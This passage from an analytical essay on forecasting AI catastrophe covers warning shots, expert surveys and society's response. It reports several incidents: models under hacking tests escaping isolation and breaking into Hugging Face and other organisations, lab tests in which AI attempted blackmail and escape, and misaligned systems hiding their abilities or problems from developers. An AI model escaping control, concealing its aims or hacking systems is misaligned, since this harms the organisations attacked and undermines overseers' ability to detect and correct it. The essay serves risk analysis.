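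One concerned participant in the collaboration, alias Ume, reasoned in much the same way about the METR question. A misaligned system that let testers see it copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown would have to be capable enough to compete with people for resources, too weak to take over, and foolish enough to reveal its abilities anyway. Ume thought an aligned system was much more likely to demonstrate them openly. Ume gave a positive finding only a 6% chance, and would lower the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 3% if it happened. For these answers to be consistent, the risk without such a finding must rise to about 64%.

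Two skeptics would react in the opposite way. Gus's estimate would rise from 0.5% to 5%, because the finding would suggest that developers are building systems that are hard to control. Kim's would rise from 0.02% to 5%. Kim worried that a single mistake could release an AI that spreads like a virus and secretly pursues a hidden goal. Gus and Kim treated the abilities themselves as the danger, while Ume asked what kind of system would let people see them.

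Ume's argument is strongest for systems that are already very capable. Less capable systems may seek power clumsily and get caught, so warning shots could be common at first and then become rarer, as Carlsmith suggested. An AI might also reveal itself because it has only a brief chance to act, or because several systems with different goals interfere with each other.

If warning shots do stop, it may be hard to tell why. Suppose that developers correct a series of incidents, and are equally likely to have fixed the problem or only taught their systems to hide it. Suppose also that the chance of a year without a warning shot is 95% if they fixed the problem and 90% if the systems are hiding it. One such year raises the probability that the problem is fixed from 50% to only 51%. Ten in a row raise it to only 63%, even if each year counts as separate evidence.

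## Society's response: the 2026 Delphi study and that year's incidents

A warning shot lowers the risk of catastrophe only if people respond to it, and their response is connected to every other part of the estimate. The timeline sets how long they have to prepare, and visible harm gives them a reason to act. Their response can then delay powerful AI or increase the effort put into alignment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that powerful AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if strong safeguards are in place by then and 30% if they aren't. Governments and companies put them in place in time in 20% of the early cases and 70% of the late ones, so the risk is 26% for an early arrival and 16% for a late one. A forecaster who assumes the average 45% chance of strong safeguards in both cases will estimate the risk at 21% for each and conclude that the arrival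 date doesn't affect it.

The conditional risks change again when society's response also slows AI down. If every early world with strong safeguards becomes a late one, still with a 10% risk, only unprepared worlds have an early arrival. The risk given an early arrival then rises to 30%, and the risk given a late one falls to 15%. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 15, but the total risk stays at 21% because no individual world's risk has changed.

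The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from its expert panel for May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe this large could happen. Two experts who both answered 10% may therefore have expected very different responses from society.

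### The same risks under two responses

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, included society's response in what they asked experts. They ran a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the other members' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

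The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They estimated harm only for risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For each risk they rated, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

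They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new protections specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
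|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Under pragmatic mitigations, only five did, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

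The same experts answered for both scenarios, so the difference reflects how much their estimates depend on society's response. For the risks in the table, the experts estimated that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe by roughly 40% to 60%. This figure is probably less reliable than it looks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Experts may also have felt that they ought to give a lower number when they answered the same question again with mitigations added.

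An overall estimate requires a probability for each scenario, which the experts didn't give. For dangerous capabilities, the estimate is 16.75% if the two scenarios are equally likely and 19.6% if business as usual has an 80% chance. Neither figure accounts for a much stronger response, such as an enforced international pause.

The 18 risks can't be combined as if they were independent either. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way, because they didn't ask about joint probabilities and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. If all the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the probability of the most likely risk.

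A shared response explains little of that range. For example, five risks might each have a 20% chance under business as usual and a 10% chance with mitigations. If they are independent within each scenario and the scenarios are equally likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 54%, compared with 56% for five independent risks of 15%. Overlap between the categories probably matters more. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly fits both of the first two risks in the table.

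### Why these are not extinction estimates

In this study, a cyberattack that costs more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if it kills nobody. Even a million deaths would be only about one person in 8,000 worldwide. The panel's figures are therefore not estimates of the chance of extinction, or even of a catastrophe on the scale considered in most of the forecasting studies.

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports its expert panel's estimate of a 0.3% chance that a catastrophe kills over 10% of the population by 2030.

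The definition explains much of this gap, but the Delphi panel also seems to be more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens by then, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2031 at about one in four. Multiplying these gives roughly 16%, below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. The Delphi definition includes intangible harm, which the other question leaves out. But some of the Delphi experts had nominated themselves, and people who specialise in a risk may be particularly concerned about it.

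### Do forecasters underrate the response?

The researcher Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters often underestimate how much society will do to prevent disasters, a mistake he calls sleepwalk bias. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he gives examples of people who predicted disaster because they assumed that nobody would act. Marx thought the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and others predicted that natural resources would run out or that computers would fail in the year 2000.

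He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. A frightening prediction may prompt people to prevent what it describes.

Schubert accepts that societies do sometimes sleepwalk, and lists conditions that make this more likely:

- the danger arrives too fast
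- people can't clearly see it coming
- it doesn't seem urgent enough to override more immediate concerns
- conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation
- the problem is technically harder than people expected

Several of these are other parts of an AI estimate under different names. The first concerns timelines and takeoff speed, the second depends on warning shots, and the last is alignment difficulty. A poor response is therefore most likely in the worlds that are already the most dangerous. Schubert also thinks that people don't distinguish enough between situations where sleepwalking is plausible and those where it isn't. If so, forecasters should lower their estimates more for slow, visible dangers than for fast, hidden ones, which would strengthen the correlation between takeoff speed and catastrophe.

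Commenters on the essay offered the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples. One pointed out that settling the question would take a representative sample of past predictions. This is a good objection, because anyone can pick examples for either side, and some of the predicted disasters that didn't happen might not have happened even if nobody had acted.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues the opposite in *Will there be warning shots?*. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since attempted blackmail and escape in laboratory tests, and according to the supplement, people mostly responded with "a collective shrug". Soares made a similar complaint about the response to COVID-19. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350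 Experts About AI's Future* that almost all of those experts thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

In a comment quoted in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Schubert predicts that AI incidents will cause more alarm than familiar accidents such as oil spills, because AI is new, poorly understood and becoming more powerful every year. The events of 2026 are a first test of this prediction.

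### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, with their safeguards removed, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Pueyo's *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* dates the first escape attempt to 9 July and the break-in to 11 July or shortly before. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible.

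The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed and that they also hacked other companies. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found that its own models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April. The damage seems to have been limited, so these incidents fall far short of the thresholds in most forecasting questions about AI disasters.

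The break-in quickly prompted three official inquiries. In early August, the House of Representatives' cybersecurity panel asked OpenAI for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach*, 2026), and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. A Senate investigation followed in September (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Inquiries gather information but don't restrict what a company can build.

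Members of Congress also introduced bills that summer. One would let the government suspend work on models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", and another would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. The Center for AI Safety lists both bills but doesn't link either to the break-in.

OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented incident" and promised a technical report, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports. On 18 August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

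OpenAI took a more concrete step in September, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It said it did so because the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The break-in may have made the company stricter, but the test results could have been reason enough. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the shelving didn't delay releases for long.

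### Responses that are harder to trace

On 28 July, 12 days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Their stated concern was that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, since a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. They didn't ask for an immediate pause. Their argument doesn't depend on the break-in, though the timing suggests a reaction to it, and it may have persuaded some people to sign.

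California's lawsuit is much easier to attribute to the attack, since the claim wouldn't exist without it. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and the lawsuit will reduce risk only if it, or the fear of similar cases, leads companies to take more care.

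The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the first firm dates: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. As of early December 2026, these are still promises, and nobody can yet judge how thorough the audits will be.

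The break-in is only one possible cause of the accord. The US government had already acted against AI models on 12 June, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's. In September, a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, set off widespread public alarm about extinction, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes. Suppose the accord had a 40% chance of happening without the break-in and a 60% chance with it. If the break-in could only have helped, the probability that it made the difference is:

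(60% − 40%) / 60% = 33%

So even an incident that made the accord much more likely would probably not be the reason it exists.

Overall, the reaction was substantial, especially for an incident with limited damage, and this supports Schubert's view. But none of these responses prevents a company from training a more powerful model. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post about the break-in, still describes society as "mostly not waking up".

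Sleepwalk bias is a claim about forecasts, so a fair test has to compare society's response with what forecasters expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed in June, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The June action against Anthropic's models didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra didn't count because it was a company's decision. If a government restricts a release soon, that will be some evidence that experts underrated society's response, though events with a 25% chance happen fairly often.

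### Why the survey date matters

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The survey was conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and closed the day before Hugging Face's announcement. On Pueyo's dates, the break-in had already happened but wasn't public. The results came out in September, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for a reaction to the summer's incidents.

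The median respondent expected human-level AI by 2032 and gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly presents the 33% as the share of respondents who expect this. Most respondents gave less than a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, and the most common range was 1% to just under 5%.

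These answers imply a fairly optimistic view of what happens after control is lost. Someone who gives loss of control a 33% chance and the catastrophe a 3% chance must think that at most one loss of control in 11 would kill that many people by 2050. They may expect people to regain control or most uncontrolled AI to be less deadly. The survey doesn't show which, although respondents said in written comments that there was no framework for acting on a warning sign.

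According to the press release, a majority of national security experts put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they think society should accept. That majority is 61%, but only of the 56 people who gave definite answers on both the risk and the limit, so it amounts to about 34 of the 111 respondents.

Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Tkeshelashvili is sure the incidents would have influenced the results and stressed the dates at the survey's launch. But the answers wouldn't all have moved in the same direction. Respondents split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, and a very public incident might have made more of them confident that they would. But 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect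 and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits, and OpenAI's delay in noticing the escape might have raised that share. Estimates of catastrophe could have risen or fallen, as they can after any warning shot.

An estimate made before July averages over futures with and without an incident like this one. Suppose a respondent gave such an incident a 20% chance that summer, and put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. Their answer in June should have been 22%. Once they hear about the break-in, their answer should be 30%, even though none of their conditional beliefs has changed. Combining their June answer with other people's answers from September would mix estimates based on different information.

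The Delphi study came out in June 2026, but it defines "business as usual" as the practices of late 2025. If outside audits become routine, some of what the experts imagined as mitigation will be business as usual, and the study's estimates for the two scenarios will no longer describe the choice that governments face. Other surveys also become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed on 10 June, two days before the government's action against Anthropic's models, so its responses don't take that action into account.

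A proper before-and-after comparison needs the same people to answer the same questions twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel makes this possible. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040, but both rounds came before the break-in. No later round seems to have repeated the questions about catastrophe yet. In September the institute also launched a dashboard that tracks forecasts of catastrophic risk in close to real time. It could record the effect of the next incident within days, but only on the estimates of the language models that make its forecasts.
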